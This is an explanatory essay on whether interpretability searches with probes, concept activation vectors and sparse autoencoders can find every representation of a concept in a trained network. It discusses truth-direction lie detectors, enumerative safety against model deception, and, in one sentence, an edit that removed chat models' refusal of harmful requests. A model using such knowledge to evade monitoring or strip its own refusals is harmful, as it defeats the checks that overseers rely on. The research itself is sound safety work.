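# Why a search of a trained network can miss parts of a concept, and what completeness guarantees are possible

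## What it would mean to find every representation of a concept

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. With most of its tools, researchers search the network for concepts after it has been trained. A concept here is a property that a person can name and label, such as a landmark or an intention to deceive. A search can find a real representation of a concept and still miss others, because ordinary training does not force a network to keep a concept in one place.

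In the best-known example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) found a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its maximum value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, by the independent researchers Fraser and Wielopolski, starts from this case. Suppose that amplifying the features we have found makes a model talk about the bridge more, and suppressing them makes it do so less. How do we know that we have found every feature that represents the bridge? If we delete the ones we found, can the model still represent it?

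Steering of this sort shows that a feature has an effect, but not whether other features have the same effect. The rest of the evidence for the bridge feature has a similar gap. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations, and it rated the strong ones as highly consistent with the bridge. That tests whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. They found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the bridge is present, partly because it is difficult to generate texts about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and this feature had the highest average activation in every case. But the opening sentence of an encyclopaedia article is about the easiest kind of mention to detect, and they describe the whole set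 of features as incomplete in their abstract.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. An activation with $n$ entries is a point in $n$-dimensional space. A direction is a unit vector $w$ in that space, and the component of an activation $h$ along $w$ is the dot product $w \cdot h$, a number that is large when $h$ extends far in that direction.

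The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent properties of their input as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it like this: if features $1, 2, \ldots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, and each has its own direction $W_1, W_2, \ldots$, then the activation is

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \ldots$$

Word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors, provide familiar evidence that a concept can have a direction. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as we would expect if gender and royalty each had a direction.

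A feature here is a property the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it, so features and concepts need not match one to one. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and wrote with one in mind, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (one entry of the activation vector). They admit that this definition is slightly circular and do not insist on it, so any claim to have found all the features depends on a tentative definition.

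Superposition makes the count harder. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, which it can do only if some of the directions are not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in this pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, even when the neighbouring features are absent. A network can tolerate this interference when features are rare,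 because they seldom occur together and a non-linear step can filter out much of the noise. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $n$.

Superposition also removes the natural stopping point of a search. Without superposition, one could find a feature's direction, subtract it from every activation, search what is left, and finish after at most $n$ rounds. In a footnote to the web edition of the paper, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition rules this out. Subtracting a known feature's direction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it.

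Researchers search mostly with three tools. The first, a probe, is a small classifier that they train on a layer's activations to predict a concept's label, such as whether a passage mentions the bridge. If the probe does well on new passages, the activations at that layer contain the information.

To compute a concept activation vector (CAV), researchers collect activations for examples and non-examples of a concept and fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

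A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and people work out afterwards what a latent responds to by reading the texts that activate it.

The bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is one of about 34 million latents in an SAE. Templeton and colleagues also call latents "features", but here "latent" refers to a unit of the SAE and "feature" to something in the network itself, because the question is how well the two correspond.

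### Redundancy and fragmentation

A concept can occupy several directions in two ways, and they leave different traces.

A concept is represented redundantly when it can be read from more than one direction, layer or component. For example, two directions in a layer might both be active at every mention of the bridge. A detector that reads either one classifies every passage correctly, so we can't tell from its perfect score that the other exists. If someone deletes the direction the detector reads, the concept can still be read in full from the other.

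Under fragmentation, the network represents a concept with different directions in different contexts. Suppose one direction responds to the bridge in travel writing and another responds to it in engineering texts. If 100 of 10,000 passages mention the bridge, 80 in travel writing and 20 in engineering texts, a detector that reads only the travel direction misses one of the two directions and a fifth of the mentions, but it still labels 99.8% of the passages correctly.

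Testing the detector on a labelled set with plenty of engineering passages can expose the fragment, because the detector would miss some of them. But no set of labelled passages will expose a redundant copy, because overlooking the copy causes no detection errors.

Templeton and colleagues suspected fragmentation in one of their examples, a latent that responds to many kinds of error in computer code, including misspelt variables, division by zero and array overflows. They had not established that it covers all errors, and they thought it likely that many other features represent different kinds. Fraser and Wielopolski discuss fragmentation alongside another problem, entanglement, where a concept's direction cannot be separated from those of other concepts. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025), the paper behind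 their post, argues that CAVs and similar methods become unreliable when the direction a researcher looks for does not line up with the geometry the network has formed.

### Four claims that go by the name of completeness

Researchers use "complete" for at least four different claims about a search, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

*Feature coverage* is the claim that every feature of the network is in the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope of finding "a unique and complete list of atomic features" and reports evidence against it.

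*Concept coverage* is the claim that a search has found every representation of one named concept. The Golden Gate Bridge question is about concept coverage.

*Sufficiency* means that the concepts found are enough to predict the network's output. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses "completeness" in this sense. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) gives the intuition that if the scores of the chosen concepts do not determine the output, the network is probably relying on information that those concepts leave out.

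*Erasure* is the claim that removing the concept leaves nothing of it behind. A common formal version is linear guardedness, which requires that no linear classifier predict the concept from the remaining activations better than a constant guess does.

An invented layer with four orthogonal directions is enough to distinguish these. One direction responds to the bridge in travel writing, one to the bridge in engineering texts, one to French, and one to San Francisco. The network's output depends only on the travel direction and the French direction. The last column covers the case where the researcher deletes whatever the search identified as the bridge.

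| What the researcher does | Feature coverage | Concept coverage | Sufficiency | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the travel and engineering directions | no | yes | no | no |
| Finds the travel and French directions | no | no | yes | no |
| Lists all four, but labels the engineering direction "steel cables" | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sets the whole layer to zero without searching | no | no | no | yes |

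A dictionary can contain every direction that represents a concept, but a reader who mislabels some of the entries will still have an incomplete list. This is a realistic worry. Templeton and colleagues note that many features may represent something more specific than their visualisations reveal, and that the problem gets worse as features become more abstract.

A set of directions can be sufficient to predict an output and still omit a direction that represents the concept. The travel and French directions predict this output perfectly, and the engineering direction contributes nothing to it. But the engineering direction still represents the concept, and the network could start to use it on a different task or after further training.

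It is less obvious why erasure fails in the top row, where the researcher has found and deleted both bridge directions. Passages about San Francisco mention the bridge more often than other passages do, so a classifier that reads the surviving San Francisco direction still beats a constant guess. Whether the search missed a representation of the bridge depends on whether this direction counts as one. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives a real case of the same difficulty. An image network contains a detector for dog heads, and in the layers just before it, detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe on those earlier layers will seem to find a dog detector, although the network may not yet have built one. If anything that predicts the concept counts as a representation of it, concept coverage becomes nearly as demanding as erasure. On a narrower definition, the bridge search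 was complete, but someone can still recover the concept after the deletion. Either definition is reasonable, but a claim to have found every representation means little unless its author specifies which one applies.

Zeroing the layer erases its representation of the bridge even if we don't know where that was, but it also erases its representations of French and San Francisco. Fraser and Wielopolski found a milder version of this problem in a small network that reconstructs colours. They had trained the network to represent "red" in a chosen dimension, and zeroing that dimension damaged cyan about as badly as red.

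### Enumerative safety and the strong feature hypothesis

Feature coverage matters to people who worry about dangerous AI because it could let them show that a model will never behave in a certain way. Ordinary testing can only show that a model did not deceive anyone on the inputs somebody tried. Elhage and colleagues wanted confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive, and they thought the ability to "identify and enumerate over all features" was a promising way to get it. Activation space is too large to inspect region by region, because its volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But if it splits into features that people can understand one at a time, they can go through the list and make claims that cover every feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this goal enumerative safety, meaning a guarantee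 against dangerous behaviour based on a complete list of features that humans can understand.

The simplest version of the plan would be to read the list and confirm that it has no entry for deception. Elhage and colleagues themselves reject this version, because a model that represents the world well has to represent deception too, if only to follow a novel. Templeton and colleagues likewise distinguish knowing about lies from being capable of lying and from actually lying. Elhage and colleagues suggest a subtler claim, that none of the "deceptive behavior" features takes part in certain circuits (groups of features and the weights that connect them). Establishing this requires finding every feature that stands for deception (concept coverage) and having a reliable account of what those features connect to across all inputs. One obstacle to such an account, described by Olah, Turner and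 Conerly (2025) in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, is that interference between features also affects the weights. They regard this as a central issue for anyone who wants to move from explaining single examples to reasoning about the whole model. In 2023, Olah had called the entire idea vague and highly speculative.

Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some or many of a network's features are directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. A list of directions can guarantee completeness only if the strong form is true and each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. Smith accepts that there is considerable evidence for the weak form, but he doubts the strong form because finding many features that are directions does little to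 show that everything else in the network is a direction too.

Smith also argues that it is unclear which concepts belong on the list. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of the breeds. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with six directions, three for colour and three for shape. A large enough SAE could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. A dictionary could even hold one latent for every data point, which would make it very large but quite uninformative, so a larger dictionary does not necessarily give better coverage. In the comments on the essay, Smith adds that the stronger versions of the hypothesis seem to predict a set of true features that a large enough SAE should converge on, and that he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Leask and colleagues later found that the latents of a larger SAE often decompose into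 combinations of latents from a smaller one, which is consistent with his doubt.

Smith also argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can act on something it does not explicitly represent. A bacterium behaves much as if it were maximising its reproductive fitness, but this behaviour comes from many separate dispositions, and no part of the bacterium represents the goal. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep scored it higher. The preference is then a fact about the whole system, and there may be no internal variable that encodes the reasons for it. If deception or the pursuit of a goal worked this way in a language model, even a complete list of the model's features would not include it.

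The chess case is weaker evidence about language models than it looks. AlphaZero's tree search is a program that runs around its network, and Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. He also concedes, in reply to a reader, that it is hard to devise experiments that test the linear hypothesis on its own. So he has not shown that any dangerous property is tacit in a real model. The possibility of a tacit property hardly matters to someone looking for examples of worrying behaviour, and Smith agrees that finding explicit representations may be perfectly useful for that, but someone offering a guarantee has to rule it out. The bridge is the easier case because steering has already shown that at least one direction for it exists, and the remaining task is to find out how many more there are. For goals and deception, it is not yet clear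 that there is always a direction to find.

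## How one concept comes to occupy several directions

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that always give the same outputs have the same loss, even if one represents the Golden Gate Bridge in one direction and the other in five.

Many training runs also penalise large weights, and we might expect this to favour a single copy. It need not. Suppose a network passes a signal $x$ to its output through two linear neurons. Neuron $i$ receives the signal with weight $b_i$ and the output reads the neuron with weight $a_i$, so the signal arrives intact if $a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 = 1$. A common penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Since $a^2 + b^2 \geq 2ab$,

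$$a_1^2 + b_1^2 + a_2^2 + b_2^2 \geq 2(a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2) = 2,$$

and the network can reach this minimum with one neuron alone or by dividing the signal between the two in any proportion. Neither the loss nor the penalty settles how many copies there will be.

A concept can occupy several directions in five ways. The network may hold copies that always fire together, copies that each have their own noise, pieces that fire in different contexts, a representation that needs a plane or a curve rather than a single direction, or copies in other layers, positions or components.

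### Copies in the same layer

Suppose the network always writes a concept of strength $x$ along two directions, $W_1$ and $W_2$, at the same time. The activation then contains $xW_1 + xW_2 = x(W_1 + W_2)$, so no collection of activations can distinguish the two copies from a single direction along $W_1 + W_2$. Deleting the direction of the sum removes both copies, but deleting $W_1$ alone does not, and if the two directions are orthogonal, it leaves $xW_2$ intact. Counting two copies is meaningful only if something separates them, such as an unusual input or further training that changes one of them.

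Two copies of a concept can be more useful than one if each has its own noise. Suppose each copy has a value of 4 when a passage mentions the bridge and 0 when it doesn't, plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If half the passages mention the bridge, a detector that reads one copy and uses a threshold of 2 is right 97.7% of the time. A detector that averages both copies and uses the same threshold is right 99.8% of the time. Training can therefore favour keeping both. But a researcher who has found the first copy would gain only about two percentage points from the second, and may never look for it. If she deletes the first, a new detector can read the second and again be right 97.7% of the time.

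Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, adds noise of this kind on purpose. If each neuron has a 50% chance of being off, a signal in one neuron disappears half the time, while a signal in three neurons disappears completely only one time in eight. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) reports that dropout increases the redundancy of hidden layers. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), small networks learned three parity problems at once, and higher dropout rates cut the effective number of features by up to 50%. The proposed explanation is that redundant copies of the important features crowd out the less essential ones. Wider networks lost fewer features, which is consistent with this explanation.

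Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured redundancy in image networks. They took the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, which has 2,048 neurons, kept a random 20% of them, and trained a linear probe to sort photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR10 dataset. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a probe trained on the whole layer. To keep 90% of the full accuracy, they could randomly discard up to 90% of the neurons for CIFAR10 and for a set of 37 pet breeds, 50% for a set of 100 classes, and only 20% for 102 kinds of flower. Different random picks gave almost the same results. When they narrowed the layer and retrained the network, much of the redundancy disappeared.

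This is weaker evidence for multiple directions than it seems, because a single direction can be spread across all the neurons. A random fifth of the neurons then holds about a fifth of its squared length, which may be enough for a probe. Nanda and colleagues also found that, for large enough $k$, a random set of $k$ neurons worked about as well as the first $k$ principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). That suggests the neurons are mixtures of a smaller number of shared signals. Removing neurons is a poor way to remove a concept from such a layer, but we can't tell from this how many directions the concept has.

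The same caution applies to text embeddings, the vectors that summarise whole passages. Takeshita and colleagues (2025), cited in *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), found that randomly removing up to half of an embedding's dimensions did little harm to retrieval and classification.

### Pieces that respond in different contexts

A network in superposition may be able to split a concept across several directions with little added interference. A direction for the bridge in travel writing and another for the bridge in engineering texts are rarely active together, so they interfere little even if they overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks represented more features as the features became sparser (active less often), and a narrow piece of a concept is sparser than the whole. Their toy features had no such pieces, however, so applying the result to pieces of a concept is an extrapolation.

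Another possible cause is that networks commit to a structure early. Achille and colleagues, in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), found that networks have critical periods resembling those of young animals, and that the first phase of training strongly affects final performance. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) traces the effect to competition between pathways, such as the inputs from two eyes. Damage to one pathway matters most early in training, and more in deeper networks. If a network first learns a concept separately in two contexts, it might never merge the two versions. Fraser and Wielopolski cite critical periods as a reason to fix a concept's place from the start. But this research concerns deficits in the input, so it doesn't establish that early training fragments concepts.

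The best-measured example of fragmentation is truth. A probe that reads whether a language model represents a statement as true could serve as a lie detector, but earlier researchers had found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure. They gave LLaMA3-8B true and false statements on six topics, in affirmative and negated versions, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 12. They modelled it as

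$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while the effect of $t_P$ reverses when the statement is negated.

For affirmative statements the truth signal is $\tau(t_G + t_P)$, and for negated statements it is $\tau(t_G - t_P)$. A probe that has learned the affirmative direction will therefore separate true from false negated statements in proportion to

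$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2,$$

which is close to zero if the two vectors have similar lengths. The negated statements carry a truth signal, but the probe reads almost none of it. The algebra also shows that there is more than one correct list of the pieces. We can describe the plane with a general direction and a polarity-sensitive one, or with an affirmative direction and a negated one. A complete search has to find the plane, and either pair will do.

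One well-chosen direction, $t_G$, was nearly enough to separate true statements from false ones. In a mix of affirmative and negated statements, a randomly chosen true statement scored higher along $t_G$ than a randomly chosen false one about 98% of the time. A detector built on $t_G$, with a second direction to adjust its threshold for negation, was trained only on simple factual statements and correctly classified 94% of a set of role-played lies and honest replies.

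After Bürger and colleagues deleted the whole plane, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They attribute this to topic-specific features that happen to correlate with truth. The new probe's direction did not generalize to other topics, but when they added statements joined by "and" to the training set, the resulting direction did generalize to compound statements on other topics. They claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

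Later work has found more dependence on context. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports both general and domain-specific truth directions in the same model. Steering with most of the domain-specific directions made the model more truthful, while steering with the general one made it slightly less so. A search for the direction that classifies best across domains may therefore find one that works well for monitoring but poorly for steering. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that even a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changes the geometry of truth directions and how well probes generalise.

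*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests a wider range of concepts. For each concept, the researchers took eight neutral contexts and computed the direction that most effectively pushes the model towards the concept in each one. In early layers, the directions for the same concept were nearly orthogonal across contexts. They became more alike in later layers, but for most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 (it would be 1 for identical directions). I would not count these as separate representations, because the most effective direction depends on how later layers process the push, and they process each context differently. The best direction could therefore change even if the network stored the concept in one fixed direction.

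A direction can also stay fixed while its relation to the concept changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with each possible answer and fitted a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. At first, telling the model that it was "opposite day" was enough to make the two kinds of answer switch sides. They refitted the direction with opposite-day examples in the training set, so that it would still separate answers by factuality when the model inverted its answers. They then replayed longer conversations to the model.

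In one scripted conversation, the model appears to explain the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The representations of answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they had been, but those of answers to chakra questions switched sides, so the false answers were now on the "factual" side. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the representations swung back and forth with each change of speaker. A science fiction story had much less effect. Over the same conversations, the changes were somewhat weaker in the smaller 12B version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4B version.

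The reversal may mean that the facts about chakras moved to some other direction, in which case a search needs examples from each kind of conversation. Or the direction may always have represented something closer to what the current role would assert, which agrees with the truth in ordinary contexts. Lampinen and colleagues find the results consistent with role play. Under that explanation, the probe found a real direction that the researchers mislabeled, and it remains unknown whether the model represents the truth about chakras anywhere while it plays the role. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a small set of conversations and could not verify what these representations cause.

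If the changes follow a regular pattern, a search might not have to start again in every context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) offers some support for this. In its results, which come only from English text, a concept's representations differ between contexts, but the relations among them stay consistent.

### Concepts that need a plane

Some concepts have many values whose arrangement does not fit along one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are independent features, so a plane that represents both is reducible. A circle is irreducible because a point's position along one axis restricts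 its position along the other.

They found such circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, by grouping SAE latents whose directions were similar. If day $d$ sits at the angle $2\pi d/7$ on a circle of radius 1, the component along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. This direction is enough to detect Monday, but it cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. So "Monday" may need only one direction where "day of the week" needs two. (An SAE tends to cover the plane with many latents, for reasons that belong with its training objective.)

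To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then fitted a plane in which the activations at the day's token formed a circle. Within that plane, they moved a prompt's activation to the position of a different day, and they replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day.

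The circle is therefore sufficient to represent the day of the week, but the experiment does not show that it is the only representation. Engels and colleagues allowed for others by averaging out the rest of the activation, since backup circuits might use other parts of it and interfere.

They also thought the circle might be continuous. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the space between two days represented the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B but found that it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather produced shifts of similar size. They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's activation halfway towards its neighbour's. This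 changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

So the weekdays look like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Representing them still takes two dimensions, so a search that returned one direction would be incomplete. But a researcher who took the whole ring as a representation of time would include points that the model seems not to use, and would miss the time of day, which the model represents almost entirely elsewhere. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for later work.

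### Copies in other layers and positions

In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Later layers can read a signal that an earlier layer wrote and rewrite it in a new direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares the directions of 17 concepts in 29 models at the start and end of the layers that assemble each concept. On one way of averaging, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.342, an angle of about 70 degrees. A concept's direction in one layer can therefore be a poor guide to its direction in another.

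The choice of layer also affects which directions a search finds. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. A researcher who tests only one early layer could find a truth direction for factual tasks and wrongly conclude that the model has none for reasoning tasks.

Networks also copy information between tokens. In the weekday task, Engels and colleagues found that the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt in layers 15 to 17. After that, changing the day at its original position has little effect on the answer. Deleting it there would also have little effect, even if the search at that position had been complete. Different components can also perform the same function, and some become active only when another fails, which complicates any ablation test.

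Some of these directions should not be counted as extra copies. If one layer passes a signal to the next in rotated form, the two directions are stages of one representation. But someone who wants to delete the concept still has to know about both, because a later layer may already contain its own version or may rebuild one from what is left.

### How much of the spread is real

Sometimes one direction accounts for nearly all of a behaviour. Fraser and Wielopolski cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who edited the weights of chat models to eliminate a single direction and so removed their tendency to refuse harmful requests, with negligible loss of performance. This is evidence only about behaviour, however, and a model that no longer refuses may still represent elsewhere that a request is harmful.

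A search can also make a concept seem to occupy more directions than it does. Two probes fitted to different samples will give slightly different directions even if the network has only one. *Geometric Evolution Maps* guards against this by splitting each concept's examples in half, estimating the direction from each half at the same layer, and using the agreement between the two estimates as a baseline for measuring rotation. In superposition, features overlap, and a researcher could mistake the interference between them for further representations of the concept. A large SAE can also inflate the number of directions by splitting one feature among several latents.

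Gupta and colleagues collected excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day and plotted the activations in the plane of the weekday circle. The points for any one day were widely scattered, typically 0.65 times the circle's radius from their centre, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii. Most of it had come from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together and left their arrangement almost unchanged. A researcher who compared Mondays from different texts, without the other six days for reference, would have mistaken this shared shift for a separate representation of Monday in each context.

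## Why a probe or concept activation vector finds one direction

Training a probe or CAV produces one vector per concept. If the network keeps the concept in several directions, this vector can match one of them or blend some of them, but it cannot list them. The training also does not reward finding every direction.

### How researchers train a probe

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg's free e-books. For each passage, they had a language model write two new ones with the same structure, one with the concept and one without. A language model then labelled the new passages, and the researchers kept only the pairs with opposite labels, so that a probe could not predict the label from the sentence structure. This left 11,854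 examples for ambition.

They ran every example through the model they wanted to study and recorded an activation $h$ at each layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. In Llama-3-8B, each example becomes 4,096 numbers and a label. A linear probe multiplies the numbers by weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the resulting score into a probability that the concept is present:

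$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Gradient descent adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels more probable on 70% of the examples. The researchers then measure accuracy on a separate 20%.

A flexible enough probe could learn the concept from the labels even if the network does not represent it. Abdelwahab and colleagues therefore trained probes on randomised labels or randomised inputs, where accuracy should drop sharply. They also compressed the activations, and probes with fewer than 80 weights were still accurate. These checks test whether the activations contain the concept at all. The compression result shows that a good probe needs little of an activation, so anything the discarded dimensions contain about ambition would hardly affect its score.

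### From a CAV to a TCAV score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) to test which concepts affect a network's output. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer. The CAV, $v$, is the linear classifier's weight vector, rescaled to length 1.

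Let $g(x)$ be the layer's activation for an image $x$, and let $f_k$ be the function that turns an activation into the network's score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

$$S(x) = \nabla f_k(g(x)) \cdot v,$$

the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves along the CAV. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which this rate is positive:

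$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

If a small step along the stripes CAV would raise the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Any two sets of photographs will produce some CAV, even if the concept is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and accept it only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test filters out meaningless vectors, but it can't reveal a second direction for stripes, because all 500 runs may produce nearly the same vector.

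### Training stops at one good boundary

With the usual loss for a probe, each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the probe gives to the wrong label. This probability starts at 50% and falls to 0.7% once the probe classifies the example correctly with a score of 5. The example then has almost no effect on the weights. So if one direction already separates the examples well, putting weight on a second direction that carries the same information barely reduces the loss.

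The probe may still use both copies. If two entries of the activation are identical, the score depends only on the sum of their weights. A penalty on squared weights splits that sum equally between them. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for any split into non-negative weights, including one that puts all the weight on one entry. Either way, the researcher gets one vector and no sign that there were two copies.

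Unequal noise makes the problem worse. Suppose an activation has two entries. Both average $+1$ in passages that mention the Golden Gate Bridge and $-1$ in passages that don't, and the two kinds of passage are equally common. Each entry also has independent, normally distributed noise, with a variance of 0.25 in the first entry and 1 in the second. The best linear probe weights each entry by its average divided by its variance, which gives

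$$w = \left(\tfrac{1}{0.25}, \tfrac{1}{1}\right) = (4, 1).$$

The probe's score averages $\pm 5$ and has a variance of $16 \times 0.25 + 1 = 5$. Its accuracy is therefore $\Phi(5/\sqrt{5}) = \Phi(2.24)$, or 98.7%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Deleting the direction of $(4,1)$ from every activation leaves only the component along the perpendicular direction, $(1,-4)$. Measured as a dot product with $(1,-4)$, this component averages $-3$ for bridge passages and $+3$ for the others, with a variance of $0.25 + 16 = 16.25$. A new probe is therefore right $\Phi(3/\sqrt{16.25}) = \Phi(0.74)$ of the time, or about 77%. The bridge is still much easier to detect than by guessing, even though the researcher removed everything the best possible linear probe used.

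The first probe's accuracy does not reveal this. A probe that reads only the first entry is right 97.7% of the time, and adding the second entry raises that by one percentage point, about as much as accuracy measured on 200 test passages would vary by chance. Yet the second entry alone is enough to classify 84% of passages correctly.

If the two entries were equally noisy, the best probe would point along $(1,1)$, and deleting that direction would remove the whole signal. Whether deleting the probe's direction removes both copies therefore depends on the noise in the two entries. When the noise is unequal, deleting $(1,1)$, the direction between the class averages, still removes both copies, although a probe along it is right only 96.3% of the time.

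### Reading a concept and writing it

In this example, the average activation changes along $(1,1)$ when the bridge appears, so the network writes the concept in that direction. The best probe reads it along $(4,1)$, about 31 degrees away.

The two directions can also differ because a probe can use one entry to cancel a disturbance in another. Suppose the first entry is the concept plus some disturbance, and the second entry is the disturbance alone. The network writes the concept along $(1,0)$, but a probe with weights $(1,-1)$ cancels the disturbance and recovers the concept perfectly. It gives the second entry a large weight even though that entry carries no information about the concept by itself. Deleting the probe's direction leaves the sum of the two entries, which still contains the concept, along with twice the disturbance.

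Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues made this point about brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), and neuroscientists now correct for it. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* warns that a decoder can give weight to brain sources with no relevant signal just to cancel correlated noise. The correction, as *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* sets it out, is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the unequal-noise example, this gives

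$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix},$$

which points along $(1,1)$, the direction in which the network writes the concept.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to CAVs. They call the classifier's weights a filter and the writing direction a pattern. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the difference between the two class averages. To compare filters with patterns, they added artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They ran each image through the network with and without the added concept and took the difference in activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, the patterns were closer to the true direction, but the filters detected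 the concept more accurately.

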